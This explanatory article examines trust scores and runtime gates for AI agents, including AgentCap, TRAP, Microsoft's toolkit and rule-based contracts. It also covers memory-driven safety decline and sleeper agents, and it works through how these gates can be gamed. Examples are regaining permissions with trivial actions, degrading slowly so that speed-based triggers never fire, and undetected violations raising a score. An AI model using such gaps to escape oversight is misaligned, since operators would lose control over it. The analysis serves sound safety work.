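# Measuring an AI System's Trustworthiness as a Continuous Quantity

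## What it means to measure trustworthiness as a changing quantity

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision. It can read files, search the web, run code, send messages or spend money. Most agents consist of a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) together with tools, a memory and a set of permissions. Whoever runs the agent sets those permissions, most simply by setting them once, after a round of tests. Some researchers and companies want to adjust them continuously instead. They treat the agent's trustworthiness as a quantity that can rise or fall after the tests, and they use its current value to decide what the agent may do.

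Suppose a company approved an agent last month to pay its suppliers' invoices. The practical question is whether the agent should keep that permission today.

### Why last month's approval may not hold

With an ordinary accounting program, the question would come up mainly after an update, but with an agent it comes up more often. The provider may have replaced the underlying model with a newer version. The agent may have stored notes on past jobs, which it reads before starting the next one. Someone may have connected a new tool. This month's invoices and emails also differ from the ones in the test, and a few may contain text that an outsider wrote to steer the agent.

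Runtime assurance is the requirement that an agent's accumulated state and actions continue to satisfy the properties that tests established, even as its inputs and surroundings change. To meet this requirement, an operator checks new information before it enters the agent's long-term memory, keeps checkpoints so that the memory can be rolled back, and sets thresholds for intervention in advance. The operator also runs drift detection separately from the agent, because if the agent has drifted, its self-reports may have drifted too.

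Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same and no attacker is involved. Researchers call such drift misevolution. According to the technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), it happens when an agent stores episodes that earned good feedback, later retrieves those that resemble the current case, and uses them to guide its decision. For example, an invoice agent that was once praised for paying a late bill without the usual second check could retrieve that episode every time a bill is late. The report describes a parallel process for tools, in which the agent writes new ones or takes them from public repositories, then reuses them for tasks that look similar.

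*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined whether accumulating memory alone can make an agent less safe. The researchers tested an agent on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for harmful code, once without memory and once with access to strategies from its earlier work, and counted refusals and successful attacks. The agent was less safe with memory. In another scenario, they tracked an agent's safety round by round and found that it held steady until it collapsed at round 60. They concluded that specific incidents in an agent's experience can trigger this kind of decline.

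A running average is slow to reveal a sudden collapse in trustworthiness. In an invented example, an agent acts acceptably 98% of the time until something in its memory lowers the rate to 20%, and an operator steps in when the average falls below 90%. If the average covers the last 50 actions, it is expected to fall by about 1.56 percentage points with each new action and drop below 90% after six. If it covers the last 500, this takes 52 actions, most of them bad. A longer window makes the average steadier but delays the alarm. When the collapse comes suddenly at round 60, no trend in the first 59 rounds warns of it.

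### Trust, trustworthiness and what an operator can observe

A manager who lets the invoice agent keep its permission is trusting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the trusted party. The manager may have excellent evidence for relying on the agent even though it will pay a forged bill tomorrow. In the entry's terms, her trust is then justified but not well-grounded.

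In that literature, trustworthiness requires at least competence and willingness, and philosophers disagree about whether the reason for the willingness matters. On what the entry calls risk-assessment views, someone is trustworthy if the risk of relying on them is low, whatever the reason. Critics reply that this describes mere reliability. The entry's example is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them near him to daydream about. They can rely on the good treatment, but few would call him trustworthy.

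For an AI agent, the workable definition of trustworthiness is the thinner one, the property of a system that would justify relying on it for a stated task under stated conditions. The agent does not have to care about anybody. But the critics' point about reasons still applies to software, because an agent's reasons for behaving well help to predict whether it will continue to do so. The employer behaves well only as long as his private motive lasts. Similarly, suppose one agent pays invoices correctly only because a monitor (a person or program that reads its output and flags problems) checks each payment, while another would pay them correctly unchecked. The two agents will have the same record until someone removes the monitor.

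Nobody observes trustworthiness directly. An operator measures proxies in its place, such as the share of invoices the agent paid correctly, the number of flags, the agent's answers to test questions, its stated confidence, or its activations (the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text). The inference from any of these to trustworthiness can be weak even when the measurement is exact.

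### The state variable and the gate

Engineers have a standard way of writing down this situation. A state variable is a quantity that describes a system's condition at a given time and helps to predict what the system does next. If the state is hidden, the scheme has four parts:

- Hidden state: xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ). The condition at the next step depends on the present condition x and on what happens to the system, u (an update, a new memory, a new tool).
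- Observation: yₜ = H(xₜ, cₜ) + noise. What the operator sees depends on the state and on the circumstances c in which the operator looks, for instance in a test or in live use.
- Estimate: eₜ = E(y₁, …, yₜ). From all observations so far the operator computes a best guess at the state.
- Gate: allow action a if eₜ ≥ θₐ. Each kind of action has its own threshold θ, higher for a bank transfer than for drafting an email.

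A trust score is an e that someone computes from an agent's behaviour and uses to set the agent's permissions. It can go wrong in several ways. Two different hidden states can produce the same observations, as with the two invoice agents above, and then no formula for E can separate them. The circumstances c can differ between test and use, and x can jump between two observations. The operator also has to guess F and H, which physics supplies for a boiler.

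Michael Judan, who writes on AI governance under the name Mobius Systems, also uses the boiler comparison briefly. In *Integrity Before Intelligence*, Judan (2025) devotes a chapter to "integrity as a state variable" and argues that integrity, like a boiler's temperature, should be monitored but never optimised. He says it must not be a single number, because people would start optimising for it, but that it should still control the system's autonomy. A system in stable condition would act on its own, a degrading one would slow down and seek agreement from people or other agents, and a critical one would halt.

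This argument fails. Stable, degrading and critical are three values on one ordered scale, so the chapter only replaces a fine number with a coarse one. Boilers also have thermostats, which hold the temperature at a target. The gate makes the reading a target too, because anyone who wants the agent to do more now has a reason to raise the reading by whatever means. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its object once people aim at it. A designer can make the reading harder to manipulate, but calling the quantity a condition does not remove the incentive to manipulate it.

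### What a single number presupposes

Putting one agent at 0.93 and another at 0.88 looks harmless, but it commits the person who does so to several claims.

Measuring trustworthiness as a single quantity assumes that any two systems can be ranked. If agent A makes 2 wrong payments per thousand jobs and discloses confidential data in 5, while agent B makes 30 wrong payments and discloses nothing, neither is better on both counts. To rank them, somebody has to decide how many wrong payments are as harmful as one disclosure. If that number is w, A's total harm is 2 + 5w and B's is 30, so A ranks higher if w is below 5.6 and B ranks higher if it is above. A wholesaler and a hospital could both read the data correctly and still reasonably rank the agents differently, because they make different judgements about harm that the final score doesn't show.

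Measuring change also requires a common scale, because even a ranking everyone agrees on doesn't show how far apart the scores are. If 0.93 only means "better than 0.88", then a fall of 0.05 has no fixed size, an average of two scores has no clear meaning, and a rule such as "suspend the agent after a drop of 0.1" may be strict at one end of the scale and lax at the other. The test has to stay fixed as well. If the operator uses harder questions in April than in March, a lower score in April may reflect the questions.

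Trustworthiness also depends on the task and the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the political theorist Russell Hardin, describes trust as generally a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. People seldom trust anyone without qualification, and a good record at X is evidence about Y only to the extent that both depend on the same abilities and motives. A score that doesn't specify the task is therefore incomplete. Our invoice agent may merit 0.99 for matching bills to purchase orders and a much lower score for deciding which supplier to drop.

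Someone who fixes the task, the setting, the weights and the test can still rank systems by their scores and compare a system's scores over time. The meaning of those scores depends on these choices, and they mean little beyond them.

### Integrity: one word, several objects

Some proposals measure "integrity" where others would say trustworthiness or alignment (the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend). The word's meaning depends on what it describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* entry, a database has integrity as long as no error corrupts it, and a wilderness has it as long as development has not spoiled it. When applied to people, integrity seems to be a formal relation they have to themselves, a fit between their commitments and their actions. But it also seems to require that they act morally, at least within limits.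 Most philosophical accounts capture one of these intuitions well and the other poorly.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, starts from how we think about people. It defines "model integrity" as acting consistently from values that are coherent, well structured and inspectable, and contrasts this with compliance, or obeying a rulebook. Rules don't cover situations that nobody foresaw, but a system with clear values might still act predictably in them. The institute suggests that this is why many people would want an assistant to comply but a co-founder to have integrity. The definition has three components. Values-legibility means that people can read the system's values off its output, understand them and endorse them. Values-reliability means that those values still guide its actions in unusual circumstances, including deliberately induced ones. A system has values-trust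 if a person who knows its values can easily predict a domain in which they will approve of its decisions. This last component depends on the person as well as the system, so the definition treats part of the person's attitude as a property of the system.

To test the idea, the institute fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions where values matter, taught it to mark which value lies behind which part of an answer, and had 78 crowd workers evaluate the results. It reports encouraging signs that people found the values legible and likable, but calls the findings inconclusive and says that how to measure integrity reliably remains an open question. That caution is right, because readers' ratings are evidence about trust, while a gate would need evidence about values-reliability, which would require putting the model under pressure and watching it over time.

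*AI Integrity* (Lee, 2026), a working paper, uses "integrity" in a sense closer to database integrity. It defines integrity as a state in which a system's "Authority Stack" remains protected from corruption, contamination, manipulation and bias, in a way that outsiders can verify. The stack has four layers: which values take priority when values conflict, which kinds of evidence count, which sources deserve belief, and which data enter the reasoning. Lee proposes to measure the first three with forced choices and derive the fourth from them. For the value layer, the method takes ten basic values from a well-known psychological theory, which form 45 pairs, and makes the model choose between the two values in a pair in a concrete scenario.

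Giving the model the same scenario twice tests whether it repeats its choice. Giving it a different scenario with the same two values at stake tests whether it still favors the same value. On Lee's reading, a model that passes the first test and fails the second has only a superficial value hierarchy, and a model that fails both has nothing stable to audit. In preliminary experiments with ten models, consistency ranged from 62% to 94% across value pairs. Lee acknowledges that forced choices reveal the order of a model's priorities but not how much weight each carries, so this method also lacks the common scale discussed in the previous section. Lee also expects updates and further training to shift a model's profile between measurements, and therefore proposes periodic audits instead of permanent certification. The paper leaves open whether a profile is a stable property or a snapshot, and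 until that is settled, a profile describes the model's state when measured but is not yet much use for predicting its later state.

In a post for the online forum LessWrong, Judan (2025) makes the most explicit but least developed proposal to gate on a continuous index. He defines the Mobius Integrity Index as a number between 0 and 1, MII = f(I, A, C), where I stands for coherent intent, A for actions that match it and C for consequences that fit the purpose. He expects systems that stay at 0.95 or above to drift by less than 2% per cycle, and others to drift by 15–20%. He doesn't specify f or report any data. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post, citing insufficient quality and its reliance on text from a language model.

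These three definitions describe different quantities. Suppose an attacker gets the invoice agent to rank a forged supplier registry above the bank's own records. By Lee's definition, the agent has lost integrity because its source layer is corrupt. By the institute's definition, its integrity may be intact, because it still acts consistently from values anyone can read, even though it is acting on false information. A claim that a system's integrity rose this quarter is therefore hard to assess without knowing which definition it uses.

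### A coherent system with a bad aim

The encyclopedia's entry on integrity contains a test case that transfers well to AI systems. A used-car dealer devotes himself wholeheartedly to selling cars for as much money as possible, and lies whenever it helps close a deal. If integrity means having a fully integrated self, he should score near the top, but hardly anyone would call him a person of integrity.

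Suppose an AI agent does the selling with the same aim and consistency. Its intent is coherent, its actions match that intent, and they have the consequences it intended. Any f that rises with these three inputs would put the Mobius index close to 1, and Judan himself says that the index measures internal coherence, not absolute morality. Lee concedes that a system that applies a harmful value hierarchy with perfect coherence satisfies the criterion, which makes integrity necessary for trustworthy AI but not sufficient.

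The Meaning Alignment Institute has a partial defence, because legible values in its sense are values that people can endorse. But whether people can endorse an agent's values depends on who they are. The owner of the dealership may endorse them warmly, and can predict exactly where the agent will make decisions he approves of, while the customer can't endorse them at all. Trustworthiness is a three-part relation, so the verdict depends on who is asking. An index that doesn't specify whose endorsement counts can be high for the owner and useless to the customer.

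Coherence is still useful because an agent that behaves the same way across many stories is easier to forecast. A high score is informative to someone who already knows that the agent's aims are acceptable, but it gives no information about the aims themselves. Even Lee's weaker claim, that integrity is necessary, looks doubtful for narrow tasks. An agent might give erratic answers to dilemmas about loyalty and security, yet match invoices to purchase orders for years without a mistake.

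### Two kinds of validity

It is hard to tell whether a measure of trustworthiness actually measures trustworthiness. Psychologists have had the same problem with intelligence and personality, and their main tool is construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures the property it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and argues for applying formal models of construct validity to AI tests.

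*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures an abstract construct indirectly, unlike a ruler measuring length. The construct depends on the purpose: an engineer asks about a model's mathematical ability to learn how accurate it will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist asks in order to compare it with human thought. Evaluators therefore have to define the concept before they can build an instrument to measure it and check the instrument against that definition. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that authors often defined their key concepts poorly or translated them poorly into tasks.

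That paper divides a benchmark into a chain of four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric for the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. For the invoice agent, the phenomenon is trustworthiness in paying suppliers, the task might be processing 200 sample invoices, the metric is the share it handles correctly, and the claim is that it may pay without supervision. If all 200 invoices are genuine, the chain fails at the second link, because the task doesn't test how the agent handles forgeries, which are probably why the company was worried. Some commercial scores fail at an earlier link. Collibra's *AI trust score* is based on factors such as documentation, lifecycle status and risk classification, so a team can raise it by completing paperwork without changing how the agent behaves.

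Predictive validity, which is distinct from construct validity, is the extent to which a measurement forecasts later behaviour outside the test. A gate depends on it directly because the gate grants permission for future actions. A measurement can have one kind of validity without the other. Complete documentation might well go along with fewer incidents because careful teams are careful about both. A score based on documentation would then have some predictive validity but poor construct validity, and it would stop predicting incidents as soon as careless teams learned to write good documentation. Conversely, a test can capture an agent's trustworthiness very well on Monday but forecast little about its behaviour on Friday if a new memory changes the agent on Wednesday.

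Checking predictive validity takes time, because evaluators have to record the scores, let the agents work, and then see whether the high scorers did better. Lee plans a partial test for early 2027, which will check whether a model's profile predicts its free-form answers to new scenarios. Accuracy above 0.65 will count as success. How good that is depends on how often a guess would be right, and answers to scenarios are only indirect evidence of how a model behaves in live use.

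Using a trustworthiness score to decide what agents may do makes it harder to check whether the score predicts their behaviour. Once low-scoring agents lose permission to pay invoices, the operator can't see how they would have used it and can only study outcomes from agents that scored well. Lenders have the same problem, since they don't learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. An operator can partly fill this gap by letting low-scoring agents work on a copy of the payment system in which no money moves, but agents may behave differently with real money.

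## Trust scores that raise and lower an AI agent's permissions

In *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 papers on agent security and traced very different attacks to one cause: an agent's permissions stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes as it runs. They want permissions to adapt to risk. A simple way to do this is with a trust score, where software adds points when the agent behaves acceptably and subtracts them when it doesn't.

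### AgentCap's rule

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a layer of software between an agent and its tools, designed to defend against prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in a document, message or web page that the agent reads. The agent proposes a tool call and declares a purpose, and AgentCap checks seven conditions before it issues a signed, short-lived permission. One condition is a minimum trust score. Others are that the purpose is on an approved list and that sensitive details, such as the payee, have support in a source the operator trusts. All seven must hold, so a high trust score can't make up for a payee who appears only in an attacker's email.

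The score t lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.8. AgentCap updates it after each outcome:

- Normal outcome: t′ = t + r(1 − t), with r = 0.01. The score covers 1% of its remaining distance to 1.
- Anomalous outcome: t′ = t(1 − d), with d = 0.3. The score loses 30% of its current value.

An anomaly is either a request that AgentCap denies or a completed call that the surrounding system labels anomalous. Three in a row have these effects:

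| Anomalies in a row | Trust score | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | nothing |
| 1 | 0.560 | permissions that require a higher score, such as sending money (0.8 in the example banking policy) |
| 2 | 0.392 | write access |
| 3 | 0.274 | all permissions; AgentCap sandboxes (isolates) the agent |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also varied the settings one at a time, in 23 configurations. The number of anomalies before the agent reached the sandbox ranged from 1 to 10. The decay rate d had the largest effect, with the agent reaching the sandbox after ten anomalies at d = 0.1 and after one at d = 0.7. AgentCap approved the legitimate request in every trial. Changing r between 0.005 and 0.05 made no difference.

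All 23 results equal the smallest n for which t₀(1 − d)ⁿ falls below the sandbox threshold, so they could have been calculated beforehand. The recovery rate r doesn't affect them because the score has no chance to recover between consecutive anomalies. The sweep therefore confirms that the code follows the formula, but it provides no evidence that low-scoring agents are more dangerous than high-scoring ones.

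### What the formulas imply over a longer run

Real agents have both good and bad outcomes, and the formulas determine how the mix affects their scores. The figures in this part are calculated from the default values; Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't report them.

Each normal outcome shrinks the gap between the score and 1 by 1%. One anomaly at the starting score of 0.80 widens that gap from 0.20 to 0.44. The agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to bring the gap back to 0.20, since 79 is the smallest n for which 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20. Because each agent has a single score, those outcomes don't have to resemble the anomaly. An invoice agent that paid a forged bill can regain its permission to send money with 79 balance look-ups.

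If the system catches an anomaly in a share p of the agent's actions, and these fall at random, the score settles around a long-run average of

t* = r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + pd).

With p = 1%, this is about 0.77, just below a new agent's score. It is 0.97 for p = 0.1% and 0.39 for p = 5%.

An agent with at least 21 normal outcomes between any two anomalies never reaches the sandbox. With 79 in between, its score returns to above 0.8 each time, so it could make one bad payment in every 80 actions indefinitely. AgentCap would detect every bad payment, but the score would never stop the agent permanently, so a person would have to step in.

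### Severity and undetected violations

Neither formula accounts for severity. An agent loses 30% of its score for requesting a permission before completing a required earlier step, and it loses the same 30% for sending money to a thief, once the system labels the transfer anomalous.

Under the update rule, each denied request lowers the agent's trust score by 30%, even if the denial was a mistake. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks. On tasks without an attack, AgentCap lowered the completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 7.2 with GPT-5.4. They attribute the drop to AgentCap's strictness, since it may refuse calls that an unprotected agent would make. The update rule also means that an attacker can put a new agent out of service by provoking three forbidden requests in quick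 succession.

Undetected violations are a bigger problem. If a harmful call passes the checks and nobody labels it afterwards, the formula treats it as a normal outcome and raises the score, from 0.800 to 0.802 at the start. Some attacks do pass the checks. In 949 attacked AgentDojo cases, AgentCap cut the attackers' success rate from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o. Some of the remaining attacks needed only a written answer, which AgentCap doesn't monitor. Others got through because the policy hadn't marked a sensitive argument or an untrusted data field. Each of those calls would have raised the agent's score unless the surrounding system caught it later.

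So p in the formula above is the rate of *detected* anomalies. If monitors detect one violation in ten, an agent that breaks the rules in 10% of its actions averages about 0.77, the same score as an agent that breaks them in 1% of its actions and is caught every time.

The benchmark results are also for AgentCap as a whole. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran five more scenarios to show what individual parts contribute, such as the check on where a payee's name came from. None of the five isolates the trust score, so the attack rates might have been just as low without it.

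### The same idea with other numbers

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling agents, scores trust from 0 to 1000. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) argues that dividing agents into trusted and untrusted fails to capture systems that constantly change. A later post by mosiddi, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), lists the permissions for each score range. An agent at 900 or above has full system access and can modify policies. It needs at least 700 to use elevated tools and 400 to use standard ones. Below 400, it can only read, inside a sandbox. A separate rule restricts any agent that violates policy in more than 1% of its actions, so an agent that averages 0.77 in AgentCap would be right at this limit.

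Microsoft's draft specification *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) subtracts 100 points times a severity weight for each violation and adds 5 points by default for each positive signal. Offsetting a violation of weight 1 therefore takes 20 positive signals. Agents that have interacted with the violating agent also lose points, so an agent's score can fall even when it did nothing itself.

Scores also fall with inactivity, but Microsoft's documents and code give different rules for this. By default, a new agent starts at 500 and has its credentials revoked below 300. Under the specification, an unused agent loses 2 points an hour, so a new one would drop below 300 after 100 hours. The toolkit's Rust code, *agentmesh 3.2.2*, multiplies the score by 0.95 each hour by default, which would bring the agent below 300 in ten hours. In Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, decay begins only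 after a week and stops at a floor, so inactivity alone would never take this agent below 300. An operator who sees a score of 290 can't tell whether the agent misbehaved or went unused for a weekend without knowing which version produced the score.

Unlike AgentCap, the guide limits gains to 50 points a day and requires seven days of observation before an agent moves up a tier, so an agent can't regain its permissions with a burst of trivial actions.

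*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) protects a memory that several agents share by blocking an agent from writing to it once its trust score falls below 0.3. Scores start at 1.0, and flagged content lowers them by 0.03, but every change is multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.01n) after n signals. A new agent therefore loses write access after 27 flagged items in a row, while an agent with a full score and 1,000 earlier signals loses it after about 290. The shrinking changes keep the score stable, but they also let an attacker who takes over an established agent submit more flagged content before being blocked.

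*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes a trust score for tools that reconfigure telecom networks. The score starts at 100 and falls by weighted penalties, a linear form chosen partly so that a single misconfiguration can't reduce it to zero. In the worked example, configuration drift, a fall in network performance and an anomaly lower a tool's score from 100 to 82, then 72, then 69, just under the monitoring threshold of 70. The weights for these three penalties add up to 0.75, and all weights must sum to 1, so access to equipment outside a tool's declared scope can weigh at most 0.25. A tool with an otherwise clean record that accessed such equipment would still score at least 75, which is too high to trigger monitoring on the score alone.

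### A rule that reacts to speed

AgentCap compares a score with fixed thresholds. The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP, restricts an agent when its score falls *fast*. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, specify it and measure its behaviour. TRAP takes three estimates between 0 and 1, which other software has to supply: trust T, operational stability S and contextual risk R. It combines them into a readiness score,

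g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R.

This is a compensatory rule, since high stability can offset low trust. Shihab and colleagues carried the weights over from earlier work and say that they did not calibrate them against data. Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the score into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. At each interval TRAP goes through three cases in order:

- Restriction: if g has dropped by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, authority falls at once to the level that g now supports, unless it is already lower.
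- Escalation: otherwise, if g is at least 0.05 above the upper edge of the current level for three intervals in a row, authority rises by one level.
- Hold: otherwise authority stays where it is.

With these weights, no agent can be promoted to level 5, the top level. Promotion requires a g of 0.85, but g is only 0.80 even with perfect trust, perfect stability and no risk.

All the results for TRAP come from a simulation that contains no agent. Shihab and colleagues generated 100 random sequences of trust (T), stability (S) and risk (R), each 100 intervals long. Conditions are stable until interval 40, when trust drops in one step by 0.20 to 0.40 and stability by 0.10 to 0.25, and risk jumps. Recovery begins at interval 60. They ran TRAP and four other policies on the same sequences. The most informative comparison is with a symmetric policy, which needs three consecutive observations to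 lower authority as well as to raise it.

TRAP restricted authority in the same interval as the drop in all 100 sequences, two intervals before the symmetric policy. It also began to restore authority sooner, after an average of 10.72 intervals compared with 17.14. Both policies recovered in 99 sequences, but they did so at the same time in 65 of them, so the whole gain came from the other 34. The drawback of faster recovery was that, after recovery began, TRAP granted 55.5% of its promotions while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric policy.

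A larger escalation margin slowed recovery, from 9.18 intervals at 0.03 to 12.57 at 0.07. Requiring a longer run of observations also slowed it, from 9.48 intervals with two observations to 11.74 with four. Changing the weights moved recovery time between 9.99 and 12.58 intervals in no consistent direction. Changing the restriction threshold between 0.05 and 0.15 had no effect on recovery. TRAP restricted permissions immediately at every setting because the simulated drop was far bigger than any threshold tested, so the experiment can't help an operator choose one.

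Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals, and TRAP's advantage disappeared. It lowered authority in only 4 of the 100 sequences with 5 intervals, and in none with 10 or 20. Authority exceeded what readiness supported for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals of degradation, compared with 0.8 after the sudden drop and about 10 for the symmetric policy. This happened because TRAP reduces authority only when readiness drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, so an agent that deteriorates slowly enough keeps its authority however far its readiness falls. They suggest adding a second trigger based on the level of readiness, but haven't tested it.

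The hold case also makes an agent's authority depend on its history. At T = 0.68, S = 0.76 and R = 0.16, readiness is 0.536, which corresponds to level 3. Shihab and colleagues show that one agent can reach this condition at level 3 and another at level 0, and that both keep their levels. This makes the level a poor state variable, because agents in the same condition can have different levels.

If AgentCap's score is used as TRAP's T, TRAP can stop lowering an agent's authority even as anomalies continue. For example, suppose an agent commits three anomalies in a row while stability and risk stay constant. The first cuts T from 0.8 to 0.56, which lowers readiness by 0.12 and reduces the agent's authority. The second and third lower readiness by only 0.084 and 0.059, too little for TRAP to reduce authority again. AgentCap by itself would have sandboxed the agent.

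### Keeping the parts of the state separate

Both designs combine their information about an agent into one number. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) instead keeps five components separate: the system's configuration and memory, the outside services it depends on, its operating conditions, the human and organisational context, and its observed behaviour. The behavioural component summarises observable events over a set period, such as how reliably the agent uses its tools. Shajari states that this component doesn't represent the agent's complete internal state, and good behaviour alone doesn't establish that the agent deserves authority.

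Permissions depend instead on evidence, and each piece must still be valid and apply to present conditions. Shajari's example is a trading agent evaluated under certain assumptions about market volatility. If the market then breaks down, the evaluation is still valid but no longer covers the situation, and the agent might lose the right to trade without human approval. A trust score based on conduct would not change, since the agent has done nothing wrong.

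Authority here is also a set of separate limits, for instance on actions, amounts and the need for approval, rather than a single number. One set of limits can be looser than another in some respects and stricter in others, so the sets don't have to be ranked as they would be with a single score. However, somebody has to write down which evidence depends on which assumptions and what authority the agent loses when an assumption fails, and the scheme won't detect any assumption left off the list.

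Shajari tested the scheme in one trading prototype, with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The software withdrew and restored authority as its rules required, and it rejected orders approved before the latest change in authority. These tests show that the program implements the design, but not that the behavioural component predicts anything. Shajari doesn't claim that the scheme protects against harm in general.

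### What a record of conduct can limit

An attacker who controls an agent may need several attempts, and a falling score can cut the agent off after the system notices a few of them, without a person watching. AgentCap also counts denied requests, so it can isolate an agent that is probing for a gap in the policy before any probe succeeds. The score doesn't have to measure trustworthiness to do this, but the system must detect violations well, and the violations must come close together.

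Raising permissions is harder to justify because it requires the score to have predictive validity. Neither Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao nor Shihab and colleagues check whether agents with higher scores go on to commit fewer violations. AgentCap's starting value of 0.8 is an unmeasured setting, and 500 harmless look-ups would raise it to 0.999 before the agent had made any payments. Even a clean record of payments would give only a loose upper bound on the chance of a rare disaster.

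*DynaTrust* (2026) is a defence against sleeper agents, which behave well until something triggers them. It represents trust as a probability distribution that it updates with good and bad evidence from audited interactions. It weights the evidence so that trust grows slowly and collapses after one confirmed violation. This is meant to stop a sleeper agent from regaining influence after it activates. Until then, all the evidence about the agent is good, so its trust is near its highest when it first attacks.

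An agent can also behave well only while little is at stake. In AgentCap, an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to offset one anomaly, whether the payment was 50 euros or 5 million. If the agent, or whoever is steering it, weighs gains against losses, this penalty deters the most damaging actions least. Human sellers behave somewhat like this. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the negative feedback eBay sellers received rose by 44% before they left the market.

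Lei and colleagues built a simulated market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Only the sellers knew the quality of their goods, and buyers saw a public count of good and bad ratings. When reputation was the only check, sellers exploited its weaknesses and misrepresented quality. Deception declined when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. A deposit ties the penalty for cheating to the particular sale, which a running count of ratings doesn't do. For an invoice agent, the nearest equivalent is a cap on any single payment it may make without approval, which limits the first loss whatever the agent's trust score.

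## One combined score against separate conditions

A cap on single payments is a non-compensatory rule, unlike TRAP's compensatory readiness score. Under a non-compensatory rule, good results on other measures cannot make up for a failure on one. Zabolotnii (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Score* that only a non-compensatory rule should authorise a high-risk action, and tests the argument on simulated coding tasks.

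### Two rules for the same action

Suppose an agent proposes an action, and software has checked it for several risks. Zabolotnii compares two ways of turning the results into a decision:

- Score rule: act if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … < τ. Each m is a risk signal, each w is its weight, and τ is a threshold. The software refuses the action once the sum reaches τ.
- All-conditions rule: act only if every mandatory condition passes. A check can return "pass", "fail" or "unknown", and "unknown" blocks the action just as "fail" does.

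The all-conditions rule is the core of Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract, a policy that specifies which evidence an agent needs before it acts and what it must do if that evidence is missing. The basic conditions are that the action lies within the agent's bounds, its information is fresh and traceable, the record of evidence is complete, the model or tool is approved for the task, a qualified person can review the action if the policy requires it, and no earlier failure remains unresolved. A score can still send an action to a reviewer or trigger another check, but it can't authorise the action. Similarly, low confidence may reduce the agent's authority, but high confidence doesn't waive a check.

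Zabolotnii's example is an agent that prepares a medication order. The patient's medication list is out of date, so the agent fails the freshness condition and has to fetch the list again. The contract then requires review by a credentialed clinician, so the agent escalates to one. If no clinician can respond before the deadline, the agent has to wait or stop. Ordinary access rules might have permitted every step, since each tool call was legitimate by itself. A score rule might have let the order through at the start if the stale list was the only problem and its weight was below the threshold.

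Counting "unknown" as failure also avoids a problem with the score rule, which requires a number for every signal. If the software enters 0 for a check that never ran, a crashed detector makes the action look safer.

The contract also needs memory, because a clinician's approval covers only the version of the order the clinician saw and lapses if the order changes. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences to test such transitions. The full contract took the intended step in all 18, while a version that checked only the current conditions did so in 12. In another 72 simulated attempts to merge code, a separately written program with the same policy and memory made the same decisions as the contract every time. The benefit therefore comes from the policy and the memory, which other software can also provide.

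### The failure-injection study

For the main comparison, Zabolotnii constructed 174 cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half contain a planted fault, and half are matched controls without one. The software should block 63 of the 87 faults, such as a file path that leads out of the permitted folder or a password hidden in encoded text. It should send the other 24, such as a change that switches off a test, to a human reviewer. Three detectors, for boundary violations, secrets and test tampering, each return yes or no.

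Zabolotnii took the score rule's weights (0.45, 0.30 and 0.25) and threshold (0.6) from a worked example in a software vendor's documentation, then searched for the settings that would have worked best on these cases.

| Result | All conditions | Score rule, published settings | Score rule, tuned in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults to block that got through (of 63) | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Faults needing review that got through (of 24) | 0 | 24 | 0 |
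| Controls wrongly refused (of 87) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The tuned score rule made the same decision as the all-conditions rule in every case. Both refused two controls whose harmless encoded text the secret detector mistook for a password. Of the 114 combinations of weights and thresholds that Zabolotnii tried, 30 matched the all-conditions rule in every case. The published settings therefore did badly because of their particular weights and thresholds, not because they used a weighted sum.

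The zeros in the table come from a second run. In the first, 7 of the 24 review cases got through under both the all-conditions rule and the tuned score rule. Zabolotnii then improved the test detector and ran it on the same cases, so the zeros don't show how it would handle new faults. An earlier version of the study reported 280 cases, but most were near-copies of one another, and Zabolotnii rebuilt the set. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment in full because the original detector code is private.

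### When the two rules agree

Three yes-or-no signals give eight possible cases. The table applies the published weights (boundary 0.45, secret 0.30, tests 0.25) with three different thresholds.

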